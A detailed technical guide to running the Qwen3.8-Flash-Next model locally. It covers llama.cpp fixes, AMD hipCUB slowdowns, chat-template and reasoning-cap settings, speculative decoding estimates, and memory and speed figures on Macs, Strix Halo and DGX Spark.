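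Pull request 27941, llama.cpp's *qwen4exp* follow-up, fixed invalid results when several conversations shared one cache, errors with image input, and a crash on NVIDIA cards. It also added a test that saves and restores a conversation. At first the test passed even without the fix it was meant to check, because its small artificial model had no n-gram table. With a table added, the test fails without the fix. The pull request also turned off a mode that splits individual matrices across several graphics cards, which llama.cpp had wrongly listed as available for this model.

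BatiAI ran into two more crashes. The command-line program, llama-cli, failed while loading and gave no error message, and llama-server stopped with an error under its default settings. BatiAI blames the size of the computation graph, which is the list of operations for one pass through the model. The tools reserve different amounts of space for it. BatiAI worked around the crashes by using the server with a context of 2,048 tokens, small batches and one conversation at a time. Sleeping Robots has since run the server with a context of 131,072 tokens and batches four times as large, so these limits no longer seem necessary, at least on that hardware.

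A user on Qwen's Hugging Face page calls a four-bit file "terrible after 150k context" and asks whether raising QSA's limit of 2,048 tokens would help, as someone on YouTube had reported for SGLang. Nobody there answered, and the problem remains unexplained. Qwen found only a small loss from QSA in its own retrieval test at 256,000 tokens, so the software or the compression is a more likely cause than QSA's design. However, long tasks require more than retrieval, which is all this test measured.

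### SGLang and vLLM

SGLang had the same new parts ready on release day through joint work with Qwen, NVIDIA and AMD. According to LMSYS, it keeps the two preceding tokens separately for each request, which avoids the mix-up that llama.cpp's early code allowed. The collaboration also produced faster code for reading from the four streams. On an NVIDIA B300, that step fell from 12.4 to 6.0 microseconds in a small batch, and throughput rose by 7.6 percent in a test with drafting. Users need version 0.5.22 or later, according to SGLang's documentation.

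vLLM's developers published a separate installation image for the model. Runpod, a company that rents out graphics cards, tested it successfully on September 3, so vLLM supported the model within about a week of the release, if not from the start. A separate image suggests that the ordinary vLLM release did not yet include everything the model needed. vLLM's own recipe has instructions for both NVIDIA and AMD hardware, and NVIDIA's recipe uses the same image.

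Neither vLLM nor SGLang is much help to most people with a single home computer, because the official FP8 version takes up 173 GiB. Both programs can move the n-gram table from graphics memory to main memory, but vLLM's recipe requires at least 51 GB of main memory for this. On a DGX Spark, where the processor and graphics unit share one pool of memory, moving the table frees nothing, according to SGLang's documentation. Most local users therefore depend on llama.cpp, and the faults below mainly concern that program.

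### The slowdown on AMD graphics chips

On AMD hardware, compiling llama.cpp without hipCUB, a library that provides common GPU operations such as sorting, can cut the model's text generation speed by about two thirds. Without hipCUB, llama.cpp can rank at most 1,024 items on the GPU. QSA ranks the earlier tokens each time the model generates a new one, so once the text exceeds 1,024 tokens, the ranking moves to the CPU. In each of the 12 QSA layers, the GPU then has to send the scores to the CPU and wait for the result.

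Sleeping Robots measured the effect on an AMD Strix Halo machine with 128 GB of unified memory. The last column shows the delay per token, calculated from the two speeds.

| Tokens in context | With hipCUB (tokens per second) | Without hipCUB (tokens per second) | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 | 20.6 | about 20 | about 1 ms |
| 1,000 | 20.1 | 6.1 | 114 ms |
| 3,400 | 19.0 | about 5.5 | 129 ms |
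| 6,600 | 18.8 | about 5.5 | 129 ms |
| 13,000 | 17.5 | about 5.5 | 125 ms |
| 26,000 | 15.3 | about 5.0 | 135 ms |

At 13,000 tokens of context, a 5,000-token answer would take about 5 minutes with the library and 15 without it.

Ranking 26 times as many tokens lengthens the delay by less than a fifth, so most of the time must go into the handover, at roughly 10 milliseconds per layer. Just past the threshold, the handover achieves nothing, since QSA selects every token until the text reaches about 2,000 tokens. The slowdown also starts earlier than Qwen's design requires, because llama.cpp ranks individual tokens. Ranking blocks of four would have delayed the problem until about 4,100 tokens.

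llama.cpp's main version now includes a fix (commit 5182cef, for issue 27856), but downloading the latest source code is not enough. Whoever compiles the program also has to install the development packages for hipCUB and for rocPRIM, a related AMD library, and turn on the option `GGML_CUDA_USE_CUB`. Sleeping Robots had to rebuild a ready-made Strix Halo package to get them. Anyone using someone else's build can check it by comparing the writing speed at 500 and 2,000 tokens of context.

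Even with hipCUB, speed falls by a quarter between the first and last rows of the table, partly because the standard version of llama.cpp still reads the whole KV cache. Lynxpda's *micro-qwen4exp* offers a tiny model with the same architecture but random weights. Its output is nonsense, but it performs the same operations, so developers can look for such slow steps without loading the real model.

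### Automatic memory fitting

llama.cpp can decide for itself how much of a model to put on the graphics chip and how much context to allow. Sleeping Robots writes that this feature "mis-sizes this architecture" and that users have to turn it off with `-fit off`, but gives no figures or error message.

One possible cause is the n-gram table. An estimate that includes it would be about 38 GB too high for AtomicChat's recommended file. Another is working memory, because llama.cpp mistakenly calculated how much to reserve at startup for ordinary attention instead of QSA. In a test with four conversations and a context of 32,768 tokens, it reserved 217 MiB on the graphics card but later needed 276 MiB, and reserved 42 MiB in main memory but needed 191 MiB. llama.cpp's developers have corrected this, and the reserved and used amounts now match.

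That shortfall could crash a GPU whose memory was already almost full, but about 200 MiB is too little to matter on most machines that can hold this model. So it is unclear whether the correction also fixed the automatic fitting, and setting the values by hand is still safer. Sleeping Robots puts all layers on the GPU with `-ngl 999` and sets the context size with `--ctx-size 131072`.

### Switching off mmap

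Strix Halo users normally start llama.cpp with `--no-mmap`, which loads the whole file into memory at startup. This makes sense for a model that needs every weight for every token, but Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has an n-gram table that could stay on disk. Loading the table raises the memory needed for the weights in AtomicChat's recommended file from about 56 to 94 GB.

Sleeping Robots warns that this will crash a 128 GB machine. By its own estimates, the system and other programs need about 10 GB and the KV cache 3.5 GB, which bring the total to about 108 GB of the 125 GB available, so a crash doesn't seem inevitable. However, the model will not fit on a machine with 64 or 96 GB. Leaving the option out avoids the problem, which is not a bug in llama.cpp because the option works as intended.

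On a Mac, leaving mmap on does not keep the table out of memory if the table shares a file part with other weights. An outside tester ran BatiAI's 97.5 GB file on a Mac Studio and recorded peak memory use of about 101 GB.

### The chat template

People who use the model with coding agents have had the most trouble with Qwen's chat template, a short script stored in the model file that turns a list of messages into the text the model reads. The template also handles the "reasoning effort" setting by adding an instruction to that text. At "xhigh", the instruction asks the model to think carefully and consider alternatives. At "low", it asks for brief reasoning, and at "medium" the template adds nothing.

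The default reasoning effort is xhigh. If the agent limits response length, the model can use the entire allowance on reasoning and return an empty answer. Sleeping Robots describes agents that then notify the model that its answer was empty and retry repeatedly.

The template also stops with an error when it receives a level it doesn't recognise. A user who proposed a fix on Qwen's page for Qwen3.8-27B explained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends "high" by default and vLLM passes it on unchanged, so every request fails. The fix would treat "high" as "xhigh". Sleeping Robots found that Flash-Next's template is identical to the one for Qwen3.8-27B. *Update chat_template.jinja*, a separate proposal by edwardyoon79, would add a missing branch for "medium", but a commenter was still getting the error for "high". Qwen does not appear to have adopted either proposal.

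Some other servers have the opposite problem. They discard the effort setting before it reaches the template, according to *Qwen Sharp Chat Templates*, so a request for "low" has no effect unless the user sends it among the template's own options. For llama-server, Unsloth recommends setting the level at startup:

`--chat-template-kwargs '{"reasoning_effort":"medium"}'`

This changes the default, but it doesn't make the template accept "high".

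Sleeping Robots instead replaces the template with one by the developer froggeric. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a copy posted by eemin, describes the changes. The replacement defaults to medium, treats "high" and "max" as xhigh and "minimal" as low, and turns reasoning off for "none". It also accepts the text-form tool instructions that many agents send, which cause an error in Qwen's template. Users of llama.cpp load it with `--jinja --chat-template-file`, followed by the file name. Both froggeric and Sleeping Robots add `--reasoning-format deepseek`, which returns the reasoning in a separate field from the answer and tool calls.

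The replacement's description isn't fully reliable for this model. It dates from August 16, ten days before Flash-Next came out, and lists a crash in Qwen's template when a user turns reasoning off. BatiAI turned reasoning off in most of its tests of Flash-Next and reported no such crash, and Qwen's model card documents the option. Qwen may have changed the template since then, or the crash may affect only other models. froggeric runs automated tests of the template's formatting but doesn't compare how well agents complete tasks with each version. In another discussion on Qwen's page, a user who recommends the replacement says it "might still be a little buggy".

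A setting outside the template can also affect the answers. By default, llama.cpp discards every token whose probability is below 5 percent of the most likely token's. Qwen recommends turning this filter off, which llama.cpp users can do with `--min-p 0.0`.

### A cap on reasoning

The model can also run out of tokens when the user asks for an answer of a certain length. BatiAI requested explanations "in about 400 characters" with a limit of 6,000 tokens, and only one of six runs produced an answer. In the other five, the model used up the limit counting the characters in its own drafts. Without the length request, all four runs succeeded, using at most 1,576 tokens each. The sample is small, but a split this uneven would happen by chance only about one time in 40.

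Repeated runs did not support BatiAI's first comparison, which used one run per file and suggested that heavier compression caused the problem. In the repeated runs, the six-bit file failed all three times and the four-bit file failed two out of three. BatiAI recommends leaving out the length request or turning reasoning off.

Sleeping Robots caps the reasoning at 8,192 tokens with `--reasoning-budget 8192`. When the model reaches the cap, llama.cpp adds a sentence announcing the answer, and the model then has to start writing the answer. This prevents the empty responses but may cut off the reasoning before the model has worked out the problem. Sleeping Robots doesn't compare answer quality with and without the cap.

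Qwen recommends much higher limits for agent tasks. Unsloth's copy of the model card gives 262,144 tokens for reasoning and 131,072 for the final response. At 17.5 tokens per second, 8,192 tokens take about 8 minutes and 262,144 take more than four hours, so most home users need a cap. The published benchmark scores may not hold under a tight cap, because NVIDIA allowed up to 131,072 tokens per answer in its tests. Qwen also warns that lower effort can make tasks with many steps take longer overall by causing more failures and retries. For difficult work, a cap well above 8,192 tokens is worth trying if the user can wait.

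### Whether users need new files

These fixes change the program, its settings, or a template that users can override, so none requires downloading the model again. Unsloth's guide and model card contain no notice of Unsloth replacing any faulty files.

Unsloth's fidelity figures did change between the early guide and the current one:

| File | Size in both guides | Top-1 agreement, early | Top-1 agreement, current | Mean KLD, early | Mean KLD, current |
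|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD-IQ1_S | 72.5 GB | 80.2% | 77.3% | 0.375 | 0.396 |
| UD-IQ3_XXS | 82.0 GB | 87.6% | 85.4% | 0.157 | 0.165 |
| UD-Q4_K_XL | 111.3 GB | 93.5% | 92.3% | 0.045 | 0.047 |

All seven files in the early guide stayed the same size, but their mean KLD rose by 4 to 7 percent. Such a uniform change suggests that Unsloth remeasured the same files with different text or a newer version of the program. It also suggests that the 80 percent accuracy Unsloth still advertises for its 1-bit version is the smallest file's early score.

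Users need a recent version of llama.cpp. The cards for vumpt's file and the APEX files still include instructions to compile code from the original pull request, and anyone who follows them now may miss the later fixes. Daily News' *llama.cpp Adds Fixes and Multi-Token Prediction Support for Qwen Models* lists five more merged changes and recommends rebuilding the program often. That is good advice, although the article wrongly describes pull request 27941 as work on drafting.

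## Ways to make generation faster

To generate each token, a program has to read gigabytes of weights, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Two methods reduce how much it reads. Speculative decoding checks several tokens in one pass through the main model, and sparse reading skips the parts of the KV cache that QSA did not select. Speculative decoding accounts for most of the gain so far on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

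### Drafting and checking

Qwen's multi-token prediction (MTP) module does the drafting. One round works as follows:

1. The module takes the latest token and the main model's internal result for the preceding text, and predicts the next token.
2. It feeds its own guess back in and predicts another token, until it has drafted, say, four.
3. The main model processes all the drafted tokens in a single pass and computes what it would have written at each position.
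4. The program compares the two from left to right and keeps the drafted tokens up to the first disagreement.
5. At the disagreement, the program uses the main model's token and discards the rest of the draft. If there is no disagreement, the same pass supplies one extra token.

In an example from vLLM (2026), the module drafts "sunny and warm outside". The main model's predictions match "sunny" and "and", but it predicts "clear" instead of "warm", so the text continues "sunny and clear". This pass produces three tokens. With four drafted tokens, a pass produces between one and five.

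Drafting need not change the output, because the program checks every drafted token against the main model. If the program always picks the most likely token, it keeps a draft only when the main model ranks the same token first. If it picks at random, as Qwen recommends, it can use a correction called rejection sampling. Suppose the module gives "yes" 60 percent and "no" 40 percent, while the main model gives them 80 and 20. The program keeps every drafted "yes", keeps half of the drafted "no"s, and changes the other half to "yes". "Yes" then appears 60 + 20 = 80 percent of the time, which matches the main model. A bad module wastes time but doesn't make the answers worse, provided the software has no bugs.

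Predictable text gains most, because a small module can guess a closing bracket or a repeated variable name but not the next turn of a conversation. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives the mean accepted length, the average number of tokens per round, when the module drafts four:

| Test | Mean accepted length |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (open conversation) | 3.47 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 4.13 |
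| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.20 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 4.26 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 4.30 |
| Average | 4.07 |

Several values exceed four, so they must include the main model's own token. So on average, about three of the four drafted tokens are accepted. If each drafted token had the same chance of matching once the earlier ones had matched, that chance would be about 90 percent overall and 82 percent in conversation.

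### A worked example

Amankulov and Mamatin (2026), in *The Limits of Speculation*, give a formula for the gain:

speed-up ≈ G / (K × d + v)

G is the number of tokens per round, and K is the number drafted. The time to draft one token, d, and the time for the checking pass, v, are expressed as multiples of the time the main model takes to write one token normally.

Qwen's accepted length supplies G = 4.07 with K = 4. The two costs can be estimated from the model's dimensions, assuming that time depends only on the number of parameters read:

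- A drafted token needs about 0.8 billion parameters, most of them in the vocabulary's output table. A normal step of the main model needs about 6.5 billion, so d is about 0.12.
- The checking pass covers five positions, the latest token and the four drafts. About 4.1 billion of the 6.5 billion parameters are the same for every token, so the program reads them once. The other 2.4 billion are experts chosen by the routers. If every position needs its own, the pass reads 4.1 + 5 × 2.4 = 16.1 billion parameters, and v is about 2.48.

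speed-up ≈ 4.07 / (4 × 0.12 + 2.48) = 4.07 / 2.96 ≈ 1.4

With the conversational value of 3.47, the speed-up falls to about 1.2. Below roughly three tokens per round, drafting would make the model slower.

By the same formula, drafting two, three or four tokens gives nearly the same speed-up. With a 90 percent chance of acceptance at each position, the fourth token is kept only about 65 percent of the time, but it takes just as long to draft and check when it is rejected.

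The estimate is pessimistic for some hardware, because neighbouring tokens often use the same experts. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (Ranjan, Teru and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap in Kimi-K2.5, which uses a similarly small share of its experts per token. Four consecutive tokens make 32 expert selections in each layer, and these covered only 23.3 different experts on average. If sharing reduced the expert reads in the example by 30 percent, the speed-up would be 1.7.

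### Unsloth's speed-up and the extra memory

Unsloth reports that drafting makes the model 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, close to the range in the worked example. The top figure is from one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 workstation card, where speed rose from 100 to 170 tokens per second. Unsloth expects smaller gains on devices with slower memory, such as older Macs.

The module is a separate download. According to *Qwen3.8 Flash Next APEX GGUF*, it has 2.6 billion parameters of its own. The usual figure of 4 billion matches the size of files that also contain copies of the main model's two vocabulary tables. Unsloth offers versions with and without these copies:

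| Precision | Module sharing the main model's tables (GB) | Complete module (GB) | Saving (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_M | 1.91 | 2.79 | 0.88 |
| Q8_0 | 2.79 | 4.14 | 1.35 |
| BF16 | 5.23 | 7.77 | 2.54 |

Unsloth's memory requirements include about 1 GB for drafting, which is less than the size of the smallest module. Allowing 2 to 3 GB is safer for the shared version.

Storing the module at lower precision can make its guesses worse, though it can't damage the answers. halogen, a closed-source program built only for running this model on AMD's Strix Halo, at first stored some of the module's matrices at lower precision. Raising them to eight bits increased the share of accepted drafts on prose from 51 to 59 percent, which made generation about 4 percent faster for prose but no faster for code. Going beyond eight bits may not help. According to Sleeping Robots' summary of the EngramHalo.cpp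 documentation, the Q8_0 module is faster than the BF16 version because the program reads half as much data for each draft.

On data-centre hardware, drafting also has to take little compute when the text is long. The module contains a QSA layer, whose indexer would normally scan the whole text for every drafted token. According to LMSYS, SGLang runs the indexer once per round and reuses its selection for the remaining drafts. Qwen found that this barely changed the accepted length. With four NVIDIA B200 cards and a four-bit version of the model, SGLang reached 540 tokens per second for a single user, at 3.3 tokens per round. LMSYS doesn't report the speed of the same setup without drafting.

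### New code and rewritten files on Strix Halo

The largest gains come from text that the model mostly copies. drluoto, in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-MTP-GGUF*, tested Unsloth's UD-IQ4_XS file on a Strix Halo machine:

| Task | Context | Without drafting (tokens per second) | With all changes (tokens per second) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing new code | 8,000 tokens | 16.8 | 31.7 | 1.9 |
| Rewriting a file | 8,000 tokens | 16.8 | 47.1 | 2.8 |
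| Writing new code | 24,000 tokens | about 15 | 25.4 | 1.7 |
| Rewriting a file | 24,000 tokens | about 15 | 28.6 | 1.9 |

The MTP module alone can't explain the 47.1 tokens per second. drluoto limited it to three drafted tokens, so even a perfect module would produce at most four tokens per round, before counting the time spent drafting and checking. The faster configuration also used n-gram drafting, which is unrelated to the model's n-gram table. This method needs no module. In this configuration, it searches the earlier text for the latest 24 tokens and proposes whatever followed them last time, up to 64 tokens at once. This helps when the model rewrites a file with a few changes, because most of the answer is already in the prompt. halogen has a similar feature, aimed at the file paths and quoted code that make up much of a coding agent's output.

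The faster configuration also ranks QSA's candidate tokens on the graphics unit, which avoids the hipCUB slowdown described in the previous section. drluoto didn't measure the three changes separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. The ranking probably contributed little, because the baseline of 16.8 tokens per second is already about three times the speed Sleeping Robots recorded at a similar length with the slowdown. Most of the gain probably came from the two kinds of drafting.

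Earlier community versions of MTP for this model corrupted the output when prompts exceeded about 1,000 tokens. drluoto tested the new version on long prompts and found no corruption. MTP leaves the output unchanged only if the code is correct, and this architecture makes that harder to achieve because a rejected token has already altered the fixed-size state in each Gated DeltaNet layer. The program has to restore the old state, whereas with an ordinary KV cache it could drop the last entries. drluoto doesn't say what caused the corruption, so it may have been something else. A sensible test is to run the same long prompt with and without drafting, always choosing the most likely token, and compare the answers. They should match except occasionally when two tokens are nearly tied and small arithmetic differences change which one is chosen. halogen reports exact matches.

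### EngramHalo.cpp

Aristo94 wrote EngramHalo.cpp, a modified llama.cpp, for the graphics unit in Strix Halo. It adds MTP drafting, faster ranking for QSA, and the sparse reading that standard llama.cpp lacks. Once the context exceeds about 16,000 tokens, the program reads only about 2,300 cache entries for each new token. The reported change in perplexity is a negligible 0.03 percent.

Sleeping Robots tested it with AtomicChat's recommended file. The speeds are in tokens per second, and the last column compares the two EngramHalo.cpp results:

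| Tokens in context | llama.cpp with hipCUB | EngramHalo.cpp, no drafting | EngramHalo.cpp with drafting | Ratio from drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185 | 21.9 | 20.9 | 29.3 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 20.4 | 21.2 | 28.2 | 1.33 |
| 3,400 | 19.8 | 20.5 | 38.5 | 1.88 |
| 6,600 | 19.0 | 19.4 | 23.5 | 1.21 |
| 13,000 | 17.6 | 18.4 | 31.7 | 1.72 |
| 26,000 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 0.89 |

Without drafting, EngramHalo.cpp is only 8 percent faster than llama.cpp at 26,000 tokens, the one length in the table at which sparse reading is active. A small gain is expected, because the full cache at that length is only about 0.34 GB at eight bits per number, while the weights read for each token of AtomicChat's file are more than 5 GB. At 131,000 tokens the cache would be about 1.7 GB, so sparse reading should help much more, though Sleeping Robots did not test that length. In Qwen's own measurements of the attention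 step alone, on much faster hardware, QSA is faster than full attention from 64,000 tokens, and at a million tokens it is 4.9 times as fast when generating text.

The drafting results don't isolate the effect of context length, because the prompts differed between rows. The best result, at 3,400 tokens, came from a code prompt. Each run produced only 128 tokens, perhaps 40 rounds of drafting, so chance also affects the results. Sleeping Robots' published configuration also turns on n-gram drafting, so the last column may not measure the MTP module alone.

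Sleeping Robots attributes the slowdown at 26,000 tokens to fewer drafts being accepted as the context grows, and recommends turning drafting off for agents that regularly use more than 20,000 tokens. The advice is reasonable for anyone who sees the same slowdown, but the explanation is doubtful, because drluoto measured a 1.7-fold gain from drafting on new code at 24,000 tokens with different software. Sleeping Robots' prompt may instead have been hard to predict, or drafting may work badly with sparse reading.

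Drafting also slows prompt processing by about 10 percent at most lengths, probably because the module has to process the prompt too. For a long prompt with a short answer, this could cancel the gain. The published configuration stops drafting when the module gives a token a probability below 75 percent, which limits the time wasted on unpredictable text.

### Whether a model this sparse can benefit

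Before running these tests, Sleeping Robots had doubted that drafting would help, saying that mixture-of-experts models already writing more than 15 to 20 tokens per second tend to get slower with it. The doubt was reasonable because a mixture of experts has to read more experts for each extra token it checks, while a model that uses all its parameters for every token reads the same weights whether it checks one token or five. *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that checking eight tokens at once on a mathematics task tripled the expert data that Mixtral, an older model with eight large experts per layer, had to move.

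Results from other sparse models are mixed:

- On a Strix Halo machine, drafting made the dense Gemma 4 31B 3.7 times as fast, but a Gemma 4 model with 4 billion active parameters only 45 percent faster, according to Sleeping Robots' *Gemma 4 MTP Assistant*.
- *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on single Spark*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, reports a 25 percent gain from drafting one token at a time. The main model accepted 95 percent of the drafts, so each round must have taken about 56 percent longer than a normal step.
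- *mlx mtp graft* describes a model with 3 billion active parameters that gained nothing in oMLX, a program for Macs, although 59 percent of its drafts were accepted. The same page cites a 29 percent gain for that architecture in llama.cpp on an RTX 3090.

The hardware and software explain part of this variation. Lan (2026), in *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that llama.cpp processes each token's experts separately in short checking passes, even when two tokens need the same expert. On an NVIDIA card, the chip's cache often still held that expert, and the second read took 18 to 34 percent as long as the first. On an Apple M4 Max, the second read took about as long as the first. In tests of a separate draft model on the Mac, generation without drafts was fastest on 33 of 37 prompts.

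Ranjan and colleagues tested ten sparse models on data-centre cards and found that many of those with small experts gained most when serving a single user. On one of them, Qwen3-30B in an eight-bit format, checking four positions took only 22 percent longer than a normal step, although it should have taken nearly twice as long based on the amount of data. These cards have far more memory bandwidth than a home computer, so this result doesn't apply directly to home use.

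The general objection is weaker for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next than its 6 billion active parameters suggest, because well under half of them are in experts that change from token to token. Compression weakens the objection further. AtomicChat's file stores the experts at much lower precision than the rest of the model, so the changing experts make up only about a fifth of the data read in a normal step. Unsloth, drluoto and Sleeping Robots all measured substantial gains on this model, and only one of their published comparisons shows a loss.

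There is much less evidence for Macs. tarruda's modified llama.cpp supports drafting on Apple's chips, but tarruda has published no speeds for it. Lan's results are a good reason for Mac users to time their own prompts with drafting on and off before setting aside memory for the module.

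## Running it on Macs, AMD Strix Halo and NVIDIA DGX Spark

Macs, NVIDIA's DGX Spark and machines with AMD's Strix Halo chip all have unified memory, a large pool that the CPU and GPU share. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next runs on all three. Most testers measured generation speeds between 15 and 36 tokens per second on a single machine without drafting. The machines differ far more in how fast they read a long prompt, from under 200 to about 2,000 tokens per second.

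### How much memory to plan for

According to Unsloth's guide, a computer needs 75 GB of combined main and graphics memory for the smallest version, 96 to 114 GB for a four-bit version, and 355 GB for the uncompressed model. The table shows the largest file that fits in each amount of memory.

| Unsloth's requirement | Largest file that fits | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| 75 GB | UD-IQ1_M, 74.5 GB | 0.5 GB |
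| 79 GB | UD-Q2_K_XL, 78.9 GB | 0.1 GB |
| 90 GB | UD-Q3_K_XL, 90.0 GB | none |
| 96 GB | UD-IQ4_XS, 93.7 GB | 2.3 GB |
| 114 GB | UD-Q4_K_XL, 111.3 GB | 2.7 GB |
| 163 GB | UD-Q5_K_XL, 158.3 GB | 4.7 GB |
| 200 GB | Q8_0, 188.2 GB | 11.8 GB |
| 355 GB | BF16, 354.0 GB | 1.0 GB |

The requirements are little more than the file sizes rounded up. They leave almost no room for the operating system or the KV cache, so they are too low for a computer that must keep the whole file in memory. Unsloth itself suggests a 96 GB device for the 75 GB version.

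The same figures are too high for a computer that leaves the n-gram table on its SSD. A better estimate is the file size without the table, plus 2.5 GB for every 100,000 tokens of context, plus 8 to 10 GB for the system and other programs. That comes to about 55 GB for Unsloth's smallest file with a context of 32,768 tokens.

### Why unified memory suits the model

Graphics cards usually have fast memory but not much of it, and ordinary PCs have plenty of slow memory. Unified memory is a compromise between the two that works well for a model that stores many parameters but uses few of them at a time.

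In AtomicChat's recommended file, the weights outside the table take up about 56 GB. Because the model is a mixture of experts, the program reads only about a tenth of that for each token. If the model were dense, the program would have to read all 56 GB each time, and a Strix Halo machine could generate at most four tokens per second.

Unsloth's own baseline on an RTX PRO 6000 card is 100 tokens per second, about five times what Strix Halo achieves. Unsloth therefore overstates the case when it writes that the choice between main memory and graphics memory "may make relatively little difference".

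### A ceiling on speed

The program has to read the active weights for every token, so the memory's bandwidth sets an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth / bytes read per token

Sleeping Robots reports a bandwidth of about 218 GB per second for its Strix Halo machine. A forum post, *Strix Halo (Ryzen AI Max+ 395) LLM Benchmark Results*, reports 215 GB per second, against a theoretical maximum of 256.

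The number of bytes depends on the file. AtomicChat's recommended version stores almost everything outside the experts at 8.5 bits per weight, and the program reads nearly all of that for every token:

| Weights read per token | Parameters | Bits per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that every token uses | 4.1 billion | 8.5 | 4.36 GB |
| Selected experts, gate and up matrices | 1.6 billion | 2.8 | 0.55 GB |
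| Selected experts, down matrices | 0.8 billion | 4.5 | 0.44 GB |
| Total | 6.5 billion | 6.6 | 5.35 GB |

The ceiling is therefore 218 GB/s divided by 5.35 GB per token, or about 41 tokens per second. Assuming that all 6 billion active parameters are stored at the main model's average of 3.6 bits would give 81 tokens per second. That estimate is too high because the heavily compressed experts make up most of the file but only a fifth of the data read for each token.

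### Why the measured speed is half the ceiling

Sleeping Robots' result of 20.6 tokens per second on a short prompt equals 48.5 milliseconds per token. Reading the weights at full bandwidth would account for 24.5 milliseconds of that, leaving 24 milliseconds unexplained.

The n-gram lookup accounts for at most 1.6 milliseconds, and the KV cache is negligible at that length. Most of the remaining time probably goes to the many small operations in each layer, which have to wait for one another. With 48 layers, half a millisecond of waiting and computing per layer would be enough to explain it. The GPU also has to unpack the low-bit weights before it can use them. Sleeping Robots doesn't break the time down, so how much each contributes is unknown.

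Results from a Mac also point to a large fixed cost per token. Vontra, in *Qwen3.8 Flash Next MLX oQ3 MTP*, measured 26.5 tokens per second for a 3-bit version on an M3 Mac Studio. An 8-bit version, Vontra's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next MLX oQ8 MTP*, reached 19.5. With the scales included, the 8-bit version should read about 2.4 times as much data, yet each token took only 1.36 times as long. If F is the fixed time per token and R is the time the 3-bit version spends reading, then

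F + R = 37.7 ms

F + 2.4R = 51.3 ms

This gives about 10 milliseconds for R and 28 for F. The estimate is rough because the two tests differed in length and a "3-bit" version may keep some layers at higher precision, but it suggests that reading weights takes only about a quarter of the 3-bit version's time.

Longer contexts add more computing time than memory-reading time. At 26,000 tokens of context, the Strix Halo machine slowed to 15.3 tokens per second, or 17 milliseconds more per token. Standard llama.cpp reads the entire KV cache for each token, which should take less than 2 milliseconds at that length.

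### A 177-billion-parameter model on a 64 GB Mac

AtomicChat ran its older 84.9 GB file on a MacBook with an M5 Max chip and 64 GB of memory. The file is larger than the machine's memory, but the Mac wrote 36.0 tokens per second and read a 512-token prompt at 518. AtomicChat published llama.cpp's memory report, which comes to the following in gigabytes:

| | Size |
|---|---|
| Memory the graphics unit may use | 60.1 GB |
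| Weights | 45.8 GB |
| Context | 0.3 GB |
| Working buffers | 0.2 GB |
| Free | 13.9 GB |
| N-gram table, on the SSD | 39.1 GB |

macOS normally lets the graphics unit use only part of the memory. AtomicChat raised the limit with `sudo sysctl iogpu.wired_limit_mb=57344`, which leaves between 8 and 9 GB for macOS, other programs and recently used pages of the table. Anyone who keeps a browser and a code editor open may find that tight.

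The speed applies to a nearly empty context. The program generated only 128 tokens, and 0.3 GB can hold the cache for at most about 11,000. The free 13.9 GB would fit the cache for the model's full 262,144 tokens, but generation would be slower at that length.

AtomicChat now recommends the 92.9 GB version, which is much closer to the original model. It needs about 56 GB outside the table, by the calculation in the section on compression. That leaves roughly 4 GB under the raised limit, enough for the 32,768-token context in AtomicChat's example command.

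If the table shared a file part with weights for the GPU, macOS would have to keep the table in memory too, and neither file would fit. The program would stop with an out-of-memory error at the first token.

AtomicChat avoids this by splitting the file into parts of about 2 GB. The table is a single tensor, so it stays whole and is alone in the second part. According to AtomicChat, other publishers store the table with other weights. A 64 GB Mac can therefore run AtomicChat's file but not Unsloth's smaller 72.5 GB file as published.

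### Larger Macs and MLX

Many Mac users run models with MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework, instead of llama.cpp. The 4-bit MLX versions of Flash-Next keep the n-gram table in memory, so they need a Mac with much more memory.

The developer nopmobiel reports 61.0 tokens per second on an M5 Max with 128 GB in *Qwen3.8 Flash Next MLX 4bit*, the highest single-machine speed without drafting among these tests. Memory use peaked at 104 GB. The prompt was probably only a few tokens long, because the listed prompt-reading speed of 9 tokens per second would make sense only if startup delays took up most of the time. The same Mac generated 36.6 tokens per second in LM Studio, so the choice of application changed the speed by a factor of 1.7.

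On a Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra and 256 GB, rapid-mlx's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next 4bit* is much slower, although it uses the same mix of formats. rapid-mlx also tested a 4-bit version of the dense Qwen3.8-27B on that machine. Both ran without drafting:

| Prompt length | Flash-Next, reading | Flash-Next, writing | Qwen3.8-27B, reading | Qwen3.8-27B, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 tokens | 242 | 25.7 | 215 | 40.3 |
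| 2,012 tokens | 615 | 22.3 | 341 | 39.5 |
| 8,156 tokens | 215 | 20.6 | 336 | 37.4 |
| 32,732 tokens | 176 | 19.7 | 305 | 32.6 |

(Speeds are in tokens per second.)

The dense model should generate tokens more slowly than Flash-Next, because it reads nearly all of its 15.6 GB for every token, while Flash-Next reads about 3.7 GB. The dense model's 40.3 tokens per second implies that the M3 Ultra can read about 600 GB per second from memory. At that rate, Flash-Next could generate about 160 tokens per second, six times the speed rapid-mlx measured. Immature software is the most likely reason for the gap. Another conversion with the same name as nopmobiel's, *Qwen3.8 Flash Next MLX 4bit*, reached almost the same speed as in the rapid-mlx test, 26.4 to 26.6 tokens per second, on an M3 Ultra with 512 GB.

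The drop in reading speed also looks like a software problem. Flash-Next reads faster than the dense model up to about 2,000 tokens, which is where QSA starts to skip some tokens. By 8,000 tokens, its reading speed has fallen by two thirds. At 32,732 tokens, the user waits three minutes for the first word of the answer.

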